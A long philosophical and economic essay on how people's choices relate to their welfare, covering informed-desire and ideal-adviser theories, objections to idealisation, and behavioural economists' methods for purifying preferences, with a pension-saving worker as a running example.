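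Weak premises can also conflict. Suppose the worker's plan offers two funds that hold the same shares, and she picks the one with higher fees because its brochure is glossier. It is hard to deny that paying less for the same thing is better for her, so she has made a mistake. But suppose she would pick the expensive fund however the firm presented the two. Under normative individualism, the expensive fund would then be better for her. It seems right to call the cheaper fund better for her, but this means putting a view about what is good for her above every choice she would make.

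Bernheim defends a method he developed with Antonio Rangel, which defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without guesses about hidden aims. An economist who uses it doesn't have to find the worker's reward function, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not an obstacle. But the method still depends on the premise that her choices settle what is better for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make rational use of limited time, attention and memory, an idea known as resource rationality. This premise may get around the theorem more directly. It rules out the woman who always does what she wants least, but it allows for ordinary mistakes. For instance, a busy person who wanted a pension might leave a form blank because that saves effort.

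A busy person who cared little about being seventy might do the same, but evidence can help to tell the two cases apart. If a colleague offers to fill in the form for the worker and she still asks for 0%, the paperwork probably doesn't explain her choice. Once we grant the premise, what the worker wants starts to look like an ordinary empirical question. The reply from weak premises may well succeed as a way of finding out what people want.

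Even when a person's choices accurately reveal what she wants, they do not settle what is better for her. Someone can use her time and attention perfectly rationally while caring nothing about her old age, and her choices will accurately reflect that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to give more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, and to link people's preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. This goes beyond interpreting behaviour, because it gives authority to choices that people have not made and may never make.

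## Idealised preferences in philosophy

Since at least the 1870s, philosophers have been giving authority to wants that people would have only in better conditions. They started from the fact that people often want things that do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them are incompatible and would be unhappy. People also fail to want things that would be good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although she would love it if she tried it. The obvious remedy is to look at what each of them would want if she knew better. Most of the resulting theories have the same form:

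X is good for a person if and only if she, under conditions C, would want X.

Subjectivists about welfare add that X is good for her *because* she would want it under those conditions. Without this addition, someone who thinks health is good for people regardless of what they want could also accept the formula, if they believed that well-informed people always want health.

If the formula is true, it supplies the bridge premise missing from the case of the worker and her pension, but a lot depends on what C is.

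### Filling in the conditions

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because a worker might know how many pounds a week her pension will pay but not how it feels to live on that amount. Sidgwick noted that this definition contains only facts, some of them hypothetical, and thought it left something out. A person has reason to seek her own good, and a fact about what she would hypothetically desire doesn't seem to explain why.

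Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), said more about how the facts were supposed to change the desires. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the times when they bear on what she wants, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards her. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survives this process or if the process would produce it. He relied on the psychology of learning, according to which a desire acquired by association tends to fade when the person keeps picturing its object without the association. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the aversion by thinking often about how most dogs behave.

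Brandt's version of C has the advantage that someone could try it, at least roughly, but it has some odd results. A desire acquired so early that no amount of information can shift it counts as rational, and Brandt accepted this. Vivid facts can also put people off things for no good reason. Someone who vividly pictured her digestion before every meal might stop enjoying dinner, but it would be strange to conclude that dinners had been bad for her. David Velleman objected in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that how they represent them can affect what they want. In the disease problem, for example, picturing 200 survivors and picturing 400 deaths are both accurate.

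The economist John Harsanyi wanted a standard that could guide policy. He based it on the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". This standard also requires someone to judge which state of mind that is.

David Lewis (1989) asked what people would desire to desire if they could imagine the options fully. On this view, the worker's wish that she cared more about being seventy could matter more than how much she cares now. Lewis required her only to imagine accurately what each option would be like, not to know every truth. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) offered a theory of reasons for action rather than welfare, with more demanding conditions. Smith argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she had no false beliefs,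 had all the relevant true ones, and had made her desires as coherent and unified as she could. He hoped that all fully rational people would want the same things for any given set of circumstances. The other theories don't depend on that, and most of their defenders expect a good life to differ from person to person.

### From informed self to adviser

The simple formula has a problem even if C is right. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it is on. It would be good for her to look up the times. But a fully informed version of her already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the simple formula implies that looking them up is not good for her.

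Peter Railton's solution, in 1986, was to make the informed self an adviser:

X is good for a person if and only if a fully and vividly informed version of her, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want her *actual* self to want X.

The informed filmgoer knows that her actual self doesn't know the times, so she would want her to look them up.

The wording of this formula causes a further difficulty. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser cannot want a person to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, and that whether it would be irrational depends on how she could come to want it. So the adviser's recommendations are limited by what the adviser could reliably communicate to her. Suppose the adviser knows which lottery ticket will win. The person has no evidence about it, so it would be irrational for her to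 want to spend her savings on that ticket, although buying it would presumably be very good for her. Railton could drop the second "want" and ask what the adviser would want her to *do*. That would solve the lottery problem, but it would weaken the connection between what is good for a person and what she could come to care about, which was much of the theory's appeal.

### Could anyone be that well informed?

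Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that informed-desire theories were unworkable, raising four objections that *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out. In 2009, however, he defended these theories.

One objection is that each person would have too many advisers. The worker cares about different things at thirty and at sixty, and may still do so when fully informed at both ages, so her informed selves may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice raises the same problem as merging her rankings on calm mornings and tired evenings. A theorist could insist that all the advisers would agree, but that needs an argument.

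The theorist could also accept the disagreement. A reader of *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of this debate by the writer Gwern, suggests that perhaps neither life is better for a person when her advisers disagree about which to recommend. After all, a definition of "bald" is no worse for leaving some heads unclassified. This seems reasonable for a few close choices, but if most choices between careers or partners turned out that way, the theory would give no guidance where people want it.

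Sobel's next two objections concern experience. He thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. In his example, an adviser who has already tried many possible first kisses can't find out what the next one would be like for someone who has never kissed anybody. The adviser could perhaps live each life with no memory of the others and get all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. Someone who remembers fifty years as a gambler may not be able to recall her years as a nun as she experienced them at the time.

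Recovering all those memories might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through that might be too unlike the original person to speak for her.

Gwern replies that Sobel thinks of the adviser too much as an ordinary human being, and that the argument fails if the adviser is allowed some mistakes. Stephen Campbell, one of the philosophers Gwern discusses, proposes that she compare lives roughly, two at a time, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks she could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Tupa's suggestion avoids the amnesia but loses at least some of Sidgwick's emotional forecast. Allowing mistakes is awkward for subjectivists, who say that a person's good just is what the adviser would want for that person, because an adviser can be roughly right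 only if there is something for her to be right about.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the adviser might think the person better off dead. Having known every kind of life and understood all of them perfectly, she might see a return to ordinary human existence as most of us would see severe brain damage. One reply is that she should consider what the life is like for the person living it, rather than compare it with what *she* had lost. That sounds right, and a theorist could add this requirement to C. But it surely sounds right because we already think most ordinary lives are worth living, and a subjectivist who adjusts C to protect that opinion may be assuming an answer that C was supposed to provide.

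### Whose advice is it?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if a fully informed adviser were possible, she might have no authority over the person she advised. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that the argument starts from the idea that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel. If the woman herself has none, she may not care about her adviser's wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

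Rosati also doubted that the adviser could have a character of her own. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of determined insensitivity. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it is hard to see what traits of her own could lead her to prefer one to the other.

Norlin replies that this makes the adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible. He also points out that both arguments target theories on which the adviser knows *everything* about the options. If she knew only what the actual person was capable of knowing, Rosati might have no objection. This retreat seems sensible, but a person of thirty may not be capable of knowing what it is like to be seventy, which was one of the main things the worker needed to find out.

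Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her current motives, so they can't help her decide what kind of person to become. The tactless woman might admire considerate people and want to be one, even though other people's feelings rarely move her. Beaulieu (1997) answers that such ideals are part of her motives. If so, her adviser has a reason to take them into account, and the empathy is less foreign to her than the chocolate was to the woman who hates it. But this reply helps only people who already have the relevant ideal.

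### Why idealise at all?

The objections so far concern whether the conditions can be met and what would happen if they were. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what reason a subjectivist has for imposing any conditions.

His argument uses a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a charged battery, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on your watch, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. Now imagine a watch whose reading *made* it that time. If it showed four o'clock, it would be four o'clock, however flat the battery. You would have no reason to change the battery, or at least not the usual one. Applied to desires, the argument is roughly this:

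1. It makes sense to improve the conditions of a response when the response tracks a fact that is independent of it.
2. If the response creates the fact, this reason disappears.
3. According to subjectivists, a person's desires create the facts about what is good for her.
4. So subjectivists cannot give this reason for preferring informed desires to actual ones.
5. They have no other good reason.
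6. So they should either let actual desires settle what is good for people or give up subjectivism.

Neither option in the conclusion appeals to a subjectivist. If actual desires determine what is good for a person, marrying the sweetheart is good for the woman who wants to.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which Enoch defends by considering other reasons a subjectivist might give for idealising. Informed-desire theories fit our judgements about cases better than actual-desire theories do, but he thinks a theory needs more in its favour than giving the answers we wanted. People also trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks this is because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that information helps them to see these facts. He makes an exception for theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary ideas about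 value. This exception is quite a large one because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealising. Someone who wants to know which flavour of ice cream she likes most might cleanse her palate between tastes, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. These precautions are meant to give her an accurate impression of what each flavour is like. They don't assume that there is already a correct favourite, independent of her liking it, and whoever designed the test might have no idea which flavour would win.

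In the same way, the woman desires a marriage she imagines, which differs from the one on offer. Sobel says that a desire formed with an accurate picture of its object is more genuinely *for* that object. If wanting something is what makes it good for you, your desire should be for that thing as it really is. A subjectivist can say this without supposing that the woman's desires have to match facts about her good. Sobel adds that nobody rigging a theory to give agreeable answers would choose one whose answers are so hard to discover.

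This answer seems good for information, but it is less clear that it covers everything else philosophers have put into C. Harsanyi's calm state of mind and Smith's coherent desires don't obviously give a person a more accurate picture of her options. She can see two options accurately while she is furious or her desires conflict. Theorists who want to include these conditions need a further reason for them.

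The ice cream test can also be read without idealised desires. On this reading, the taster already wanted to enjoy her ice cream and learned from the test how to do so. Donald Hubin takes this approach, appealing only to what a person *already* wants for its own sake. If the woman wants companionship and the marriage won't provide it, she is mistaken about the means, and we don't need to consult a hypothetical self to say so. But Enoch asks Hubin why only some of a person's actual desires should count.

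In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch still objected, after Sobel's reply, that such theorists privilege some responses over others. One could press a version of this objection against Sobel. Even if informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, other desires are stronger, have lasted longer, or matter more to the person's sense of who she is. A subjectivist still has to explain why accuracy gives a desire more authority than any of these features does.

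Marko Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, defends idealising by analogy with colour. Even if being yellow is just a matter of looking yellow to people, we can specify which people and what lighting, so a yellow car doesn't stop being yellow at dusk. The analogy shows that a theory can make facts depend on our responses without counting every response. But people mostly agree about what light is good for judging a car's colour, and they agree much less about what conditions are good for wanting things.

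Dorsey thinks that both sides misunderstand what idealisation is for. He agrees that subjectivists must idealise people's attitudes, but thinks most of them have the wrong idea of how to do it. In earlier work he had argued that a subjectivist theory of welfare should be based on people's beliefs about what is good for them rather than on their desires. On such a theory, the natural way to idealise is to make a person's own judgements consistent with each other. The worker thinks a secure old age would be good for her but also treats her present saving as good enough. Making these judgements consistent would bring out what *she* thinks, without replacing it with the view of a better-informed stranger. The weakness is that a person's judgements about her own good can be consistent and still rest on false beliefs, for example about the man she is about to marry.

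### Which idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to subjectivism, but he argues that even if subjectivists are entitled to idealise, different reasonable ways of idealising the same person are likely to produce different wants. He also argues that there may be no fact about which way is right.

One of his examples is a novel that tends to turn its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. A woman who cares a great deal about other people learns that it would have this effect on her. If her informed self has read the novel, her good may be an egoist's good. Today she regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Someone who believed in independent facts about value could ask which of these views was closer to the truth, but a subjectivist can't, because subjectivism defines the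 woman's good as whatever comes out of the right process, and the dispute is about which process is right.

The order of learning may also matter. A woman who nurses the dying for ten years and then studies economics may weigh comfort against achievement differently than if she had studied economics first, even if she ends up knowing the same facts.

Carlsmith considers three possible bases for a rule for choosing the idealisation process. The first would be independent of the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since someone who knew everything could not later learn of a fact she had missed. But a mind that could hold all the facts would hardly be recognisable as hers. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light whose point no human could understand. And if knowing facts about the world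 can't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake, it is hard to see how knowing more facts would.

The rule might come from the person's actual attitudes about how she would like to be improved. But she may be torn about that too, just as she is about what to do with her bonus. If she isn't, the theory makes her present opinion about improvement infallible, so that someone who was happy to let a charismatic preacher remove all her doubts could not be making a mistake.

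Or the rule might come from her *idealised* attitudes about how to idealise her. That is circular, because we need to know how to idealise her before we can find out what those attitudes are. Requiring her to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help much, since successful brainwashing would meet that requirement. Appealing to reflective equilibrium has a similar problem, because a person might reach more than one equilibrium.

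All this may matter less than it seems to, because most reasonable processes might lead to the same result. Even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of him would want to devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by any of their standards. Similarly, if every plausible version of the worker would save something and they differed only over whether to save 6% or 12%, the theory would count saving nothing as a mistake, and she could live with some vagueness about the rest. Whether people's informed wants are that close together is an empirical question, which thought experiments can't answer.

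Instead of relying on agreement, Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves are only possible advisers and that she decides which to trust. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. If he is right, the subjectivist's formula can't by itself take us from facts to what people should want, because what someone would want under C has no authority over her until she grants it. A critic might say that this makes her present choice infallible instead. Carlsmith accepts something close to that, and admits he has not worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

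### Defining what is good and finding it out

Many of these difficulties arise because the theories *define* a person's good as what her informed self would want. Her informed self must therefore have a preference in every case, and that preference must be right. Someone who uses informed wants only as evidence of what is good can accept some gaps and mistakes. A visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't think their recommendations make the food good, and she needn't worry if two of them disagree.

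Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should pursue is an example of this second use. He called it coherent extrapolated volition and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were. The AI would work out how people's wishes would develop under these improvements and be guided by the resulting wishes where they agreed.

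crazy88 and the co-author interpret the proposal as a way for an AI to learn what is good for people accurately enough to produce a future they would find good to live in, not as a definition of what is good for them. They consider a variant, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many improved versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and bargain. Disagreement between advisers is no longer an objection, because the parliament can resolve it this way. The members also don't need amnesia, because none of them has to live more than one life.

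No member of the parliament has experienced every life, so members may misjudge the ones they haven't lived. Choosing members at random would be a bad idea if most of the possible members had gone mad. The members might also still decide that the actual person was too limited to be worth keeping alive. The misjudgements alone would probably make the parliament fail as a definition of her good, but it might still be a better method than giving her whatever she asks for.

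Enoch's watch example no longer counts against idealising when informed wants are used in this way. The wants are now supposed to track something, so it makes sense to correct them, as economists try to do when they remove mistakes from people's choices to get "purified" preferences. But someone then has to explain what the wants track and why well-informed people are good at tracking it. The visitor can test the local people's advice by eating at the restaurant, but the worker at seventy can check only whether she is glad she saved. An argument from gladness needs a bridge premise as much as an argument from regret does.

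## Reconstructing preferences by removing mistakes

Economists who advise governments on pensions or taxes usually treat what people choose as better for them than the alternatives. When a person's choices conflict, many behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the standard theory, try to recover a better set of preferences by removing mistakes. Hausman calls this "preference purification". It requires much less than full information, since the economist needs to know only what the person would have chosen without certain errors, but someone still has to decide which choices were errors.

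### A rule that leaves gaps

The method that Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel starts with a rule that removes nothing. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, states it roughly as follows:

x ranks above y if and only if, in every choice that counts, she never chooses y when x is available.

A choice here consists of a menu and a frame, such as the default on a form. To decide what belongs to the frame, Bernheim suggests asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour is part of the option. If someone orders lunch in advance, their hunger when ordering is part of the frame, but their hunger when eating is part of the option.

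If her choices are consistent and frames never affect them, the rule gives the ordinary revealed ranking. If she would choose x in one frame and y in another, the rule leaves the pair unranked, so the economist doesn't have to settle the conflict between context-independence and consumer sovereignty. For example, if she would sell a vase for $3 in one frame but hold out for $5 in another, the economist concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

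The rule gives an odd result for the worker who never fills in her pension form. Both firms let her pick 0%, 3% or 8%.

- At the first firm she takes 0% when she could have 3%, and at the second she takes 3% when she could have 0%. Neither ranks above the other.
- She never takes 8%, although both forms allow it. So 0% and 3% both rank above 8%.

The rate that she says she ought to save comes last, because telling a colleague about it isn't a choice. (The calculation assumes that she would also turn down 8% on any shorter menu.)

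This result depends on which forms she has been given. She leaves every form blank, so at a third firm with a default of 8% she would presumably save 8%. Bernheim and Rangel's rule covers what a person *would* choose as well as what she has chosen. If the third form counts, 8% no longer ranks below anything. In general, counting more choices can remove rankings but never add them, and discarding choices does the reverse.

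| Choices that count | Result |
|---|---|
| The two forms she has met | 0% and 3% unranked, both above 8% |
| Those two and a form with an 8% default | All three unranked |
| Only a choice after neutral advice, in which she picks 8% | 8% above the other two |

(In the last row, the comparison between 0% and 3% depends on which she would take, after the same advice, if 8% were not on offer.)

The rule's first attractive property is that it never ranks options in a circle. Suppose that, when offered two bonus options at a time, she picks the pension payment over the holiday, the holiday over a third option, and the third option over the pension payment. If she is then offered all three together, she has to take one. If she takes the holiday, she has chosen it while the pension payment was available, so the rule no longer ranks the pension payment above it. Taking either of the other two would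 break the circle in the same way.

The other is that if she picks something from a menu in a choice that counts, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel proved that, of all the rankings with this property, theirs compares the most pairs. But the proof doesn't show that economists should defer to her choices. Bernheim offers two kinds of reasons to defer. People may tend to be better off when they get what they would choose, or it may be good that they get it whether or not they are better off. He admits that the first is hard to test, and the second isn't a claim about well-being.

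### What makes a choice a mistake

When all three rates are unranked, the economist has no advice to give. To get further, she has to discard some choices, and the usual reason for discarding a choice is that it was a mistake. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, but they also infer her true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. To avoid this circle, Bernheim proposes a definition with two parts:

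1. She chose on the basis of an understanding of her options that doesn't fit the information available to her.
2. The menu contained something else that she would have chosen instead in a setting where she understood her options.

In one of his examples, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she picks it. This satisfies the first condition. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she would pick after looking again. If she also likes pears better than apples, she made the right choice by luck.

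Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the other, she may just have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a misunderstanding. By this standard, a worker who wishes at seventy that she had saved more has not shown that she made a mistake at thirty.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about what a person cares about for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. He thinks behavioural economists have found errors only in indirect judgements. An analyst who thinks someone likes apples too much merely disagrees with her. This view assumes that a properly informed person is the best judge of her own well-being. Bernheim's arguments for that assumption, that it is her life and that only she knows how she feels, are philosophical rather than experimental.

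Bernheim is strict about what counts as evidence of misunderstanding. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistaken. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew what the taxes were. Bernheim suggests that seeing the full price may have made shoppers think harder about giving money to the government, which would change how they weighed the purchase without correcting any error.

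Bernheim also worked on an experiment that meets his standard better. He, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi asked people to value pairs of investments like these:

- $10 that grows at 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days
- $24 in 15 days

The two investments are worth the same, apart from rounding. If someone would pay less for the first and also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to discard that price and trust the other. The gap between the two prices is the most they could lose by misjudging the first investment. The researchers then taught people about compound interest. Their knowledge improved and their valuations rose, which is the right direction to correct the usual underestimate, but their choices were no better overall. They had responded indiscriminately to the motivational parts of the lesson rather than to its content. A researcher who assumed that people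 should value investments more highly would have judged the lesson a success.

Bernheim imagines applying the method to retirement saving. Norman, who knows little about finance, would save nothing if left alone and 10% after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. After an expert explained the facts without recommending a choice, he would save 8%, or 10% if his only options were 0% and 10%. Bernheim discards the first two choices because Norman didn't understand what he was choosing. He concludes that consulting an expert is best, and that the advertisements are second best if the government can't afford advisers for everyone.

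Unlike Norman, the worker may understand her pension and simply never have got round to the form. Her two blank forms would then involve no misunderstanding, so both would still count. The three rates would be unranked, even if she would choose 8% after an afternoon with an adviser. To rank 8% first, the economist also has to treat putting things off as a mistake.

When people plan to save and then spend, economists tend to treat the plan as their true preference and the spending as a mistake. Bernheim replies that the mistake might equally be in the plan, since people may be too intellectual about the future when they plan and appreciate the present properly only when it arrives. He wonders whether his colleagues are "successful workaholics" who think everyone should be more like them. He makes an exception for drug addiction, because he thinks there is evidence that the drug disrupts how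 the brain learns to predict rewards.

### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a broader standard, which would cover procrastination. In *Nudge* (2008), they imagine the manager of a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food is at the front. She has to put something there, so they recommend the arrangement that leaves customers better off "as judged by themselves". In their view, she should steer customers away from decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

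Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, ask what a person without those limits would do. Joe is an ordinary customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.

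If these facts settled which option was better for him, he would work it out and act on it. But they may not settle it, because no formula determines how much health a given pleasure is worth. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever food is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that taking it would break. His choice may therefore also depend on the display, so the manager can't use that choice to decide how to arrange the food.

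If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. It would be strange to say that Joe had that preference all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural economists implicitly picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the shell distorts information and fails to carry out decisions, but the agent always knows what it prefers. They find this surprising because behavioural economists set out to replace assumptions about rationality with psychology.

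They don't think every correction requires this picture. Because tariffs are complicated, some households choose a supplier that charges more for the same energy. Price ranks these options regardless of anyone's attitudes, as it does for the two pension funds that hold the same shares, but nothing similar ranks cake against fruit.

The argument depends on the assumption that the reasons don't rank cake against fruit. That is plausible for a snack, but it is less plausible that perfect reasoning would leave all pension savings rates unranked. It might rule out saving nothing without settling whether 7% or 9% was better. A default could then sway even SuperReasoner between 7% and 9%, but not down to 0%. So the cafeteria case seems to show that purified preferences will often have gaps, not that there is never anything to purify. Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows for such gaps, but the gaps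 are more awkward for Thaler and Sunstein, whose cafeteria manager has to put something at the front.

Some economists fill the gaps with a mathematical model. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor can fit these answers to a model in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little, then replace those weights with the true probabilities to get a consistent set of preferences.

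Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error at all. The survey stated the probabilities, and someone told that a risk is 1% would say it is 1% if asked. He chose *as if* he believed something else, but that doesn't show he reasoned from a false belief. They would accept the method if economists described it as tidying data to fit a model. An economist who maps unemployment has to assign one address to a person with two homes, and nobody thinks this reveals where that person really lives. Similarly, the doctor has to decide somehow and may reasonably want her decisions to be consistent, but consistency is then a standard she has brought to the case.

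### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman denied that purification needs an inner agent in a comment on this critique. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say from these ordinary facts that he would prefer fruit if he were not making a mistake.

In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that by "inner rational agent" they mean an assumed capacity to reach the same ranking in every context by reasoning without error. They never accused economists of believing in a little person inside each of us. They then add to Hausman's example. Joe also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, thinking about his waistline, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria hungry and been able to afford only fruit,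 he would have regretted that. Asking him which mood is closest to his true self might not help, because his answer could depend on his mood.

This shows only that Joe's regrets could point both ways. If he regretted cake every week and fruit hardly ever, that would be some evidence about what mattered to him, and psychologists could measure how often people's regrets are that lopsided. Infante and colleagues would presumably answer that how often Joe thinks about cake in front of mirrors is also an accident of context, but that would not make every such pattern uninformative.

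Another defence doesn't rely on any claim about how Joe reasons. It defines purified preferences as those he would have after the smallest change that would make his attitudes fit together. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. These attitudes conflict, however he formed them. Replacing his intention to choose cake would remove the conflict, and we can see this without assuming that he has an inner agent.

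Dropping his intention to stay healthy would also remove the inconsistency. Coherence doesn't favour either change, just as it didn't settle whether the ruler should kill his rival or give up power. A defender can break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people. That may be reasonable if preferences are only evidence of welfare, but the defender is then using a premise about what is good for people to decide which of Joe's attitudes to keep.

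Roberto Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) also rejects the objection about inner agents. This seems right, at least for informed preferences. Joe might prefer fruit if he knew more, even if no part of him prefers it now.

However, Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that hypothetical preferences have their own problem. If purified preferences already exist in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would prefer in better conditions, they may reveal little about what people want now. For example, a filmgoer who already knew the film times would not want to look them up, but the actual filmgoer, who doesn't know them, has good reason to.

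Thoma's solution is to treat preferences as conclusions that a person draws from her more basic attitudes about what matters. An economist may correct errors in her reasoning but not the basic attitudes themselves, so a preference counts as mistaken only by her own standards. Thoma thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method, as Bernheim now interprets it, respects this limit, because it corrects misunderstandings about means and accepts that a person may weigh her ends differently in different contexts.

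This makes it possible to improve on people's choices without overruling their ends, but it doesn't show that economists should respect those ends. Thoma assumes that they should defer to a person's own view of her interests, and notes that people defend this ideal on different grounds, including the value of autonomy and doubt about how well anyone can judge what is good for someone else. It can also be hard to tell a basic attitude from a faulty step. If the worker cares little about her life at seventy, she may value the present more, or she may have failed to imagine being old. An economist who follows Thoma should defer to her in the first case and could correct her in the second.

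### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's own proposal is to rank the sets of options people choose from, rather than what they choose. According to his opportunity criterion, as Thoma reports it, a person's welfare increases whenever she keeps all her old options and gains at least one more. A pension plan that lets her save 0%, 3% or 8% is therefore better for her than one that allows only 0% or 3%, whichever rate she chooses. The worker's two firms offer the same rates, so neither default is better by this criterion.

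An economist who uses this criterion does not need to decide which of a person's choices were mistakes, and does not advise a planner who looks after that person. Sugden wants economists to address citizens directly and show them that a proposal is in their interests. He thinks that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices.

Sugden's criterion doesn't prescribe what people should want, but it is still prescriptive, because it relies on the disputable value judgement that more options are better for them. Bernheim describes a shopper, loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who buys strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. By Sugden's criterion, the bigger display is better for him even though it leads him to buy no jam. Similarly, a dieter might be glad of a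 restaurant that served no puddings. Sugden argues that everyone can see that wider opportunities are in their continuing interest, but the dieter might disagree, and an economist who applied the criterion would then be relying on a view about her good that she doesn't share.

Sugden's premise is still weaker than most. An economist can accept it without any opinion about pensions or cake. But the criterion seldom applies to hard cases. Most policies take away some options and add others, as when a government raises taxes to pay for a state pension, so neither the old menu nor the new one contains the other.

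### Testing the tests for mistakes

Removing mistakes requires a reliable way to find them. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. They prefer this term to "mistake" because someone may sensibly use a rough shortcut to save effort.

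People in the main experiment chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $14 for sure or a 50% chance of $30. The certain sum was $1 less than the gamble's average payout in about half the tasks and $1 more in the rest. Someone who cared only about the average would have taken the safe option about half the time, but people took it 74% of the time. When the researchers divided both chances of winning by five, people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow for this shift. The researchers wanted to know whether the caution and the shift were errors or real preferences.

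The three methods gave different answers:

- The first was to check whether people understood the options, as Bernheim recommends. Those who correctly filled in a table of chances and prizes were slightly *more* cautious than those who didn't, and they showed a larger shift. So misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain either pattern.
- The second was to ask how confident people were in each choice. When their confidence was below 50 out of 100, they took the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. If low confidence indicates an error, it was the *lack* of caution that was mistaken.
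- The third was to look for the same patterns in a task with a right answer. The researchers replaced the gamble with a sum to work out, such as 0.5 × $30, paid for certain. People still favoured the option that needed no arithmetic, even when it paid less. If the same errors lie behind both tasks, the caution was mistaken.

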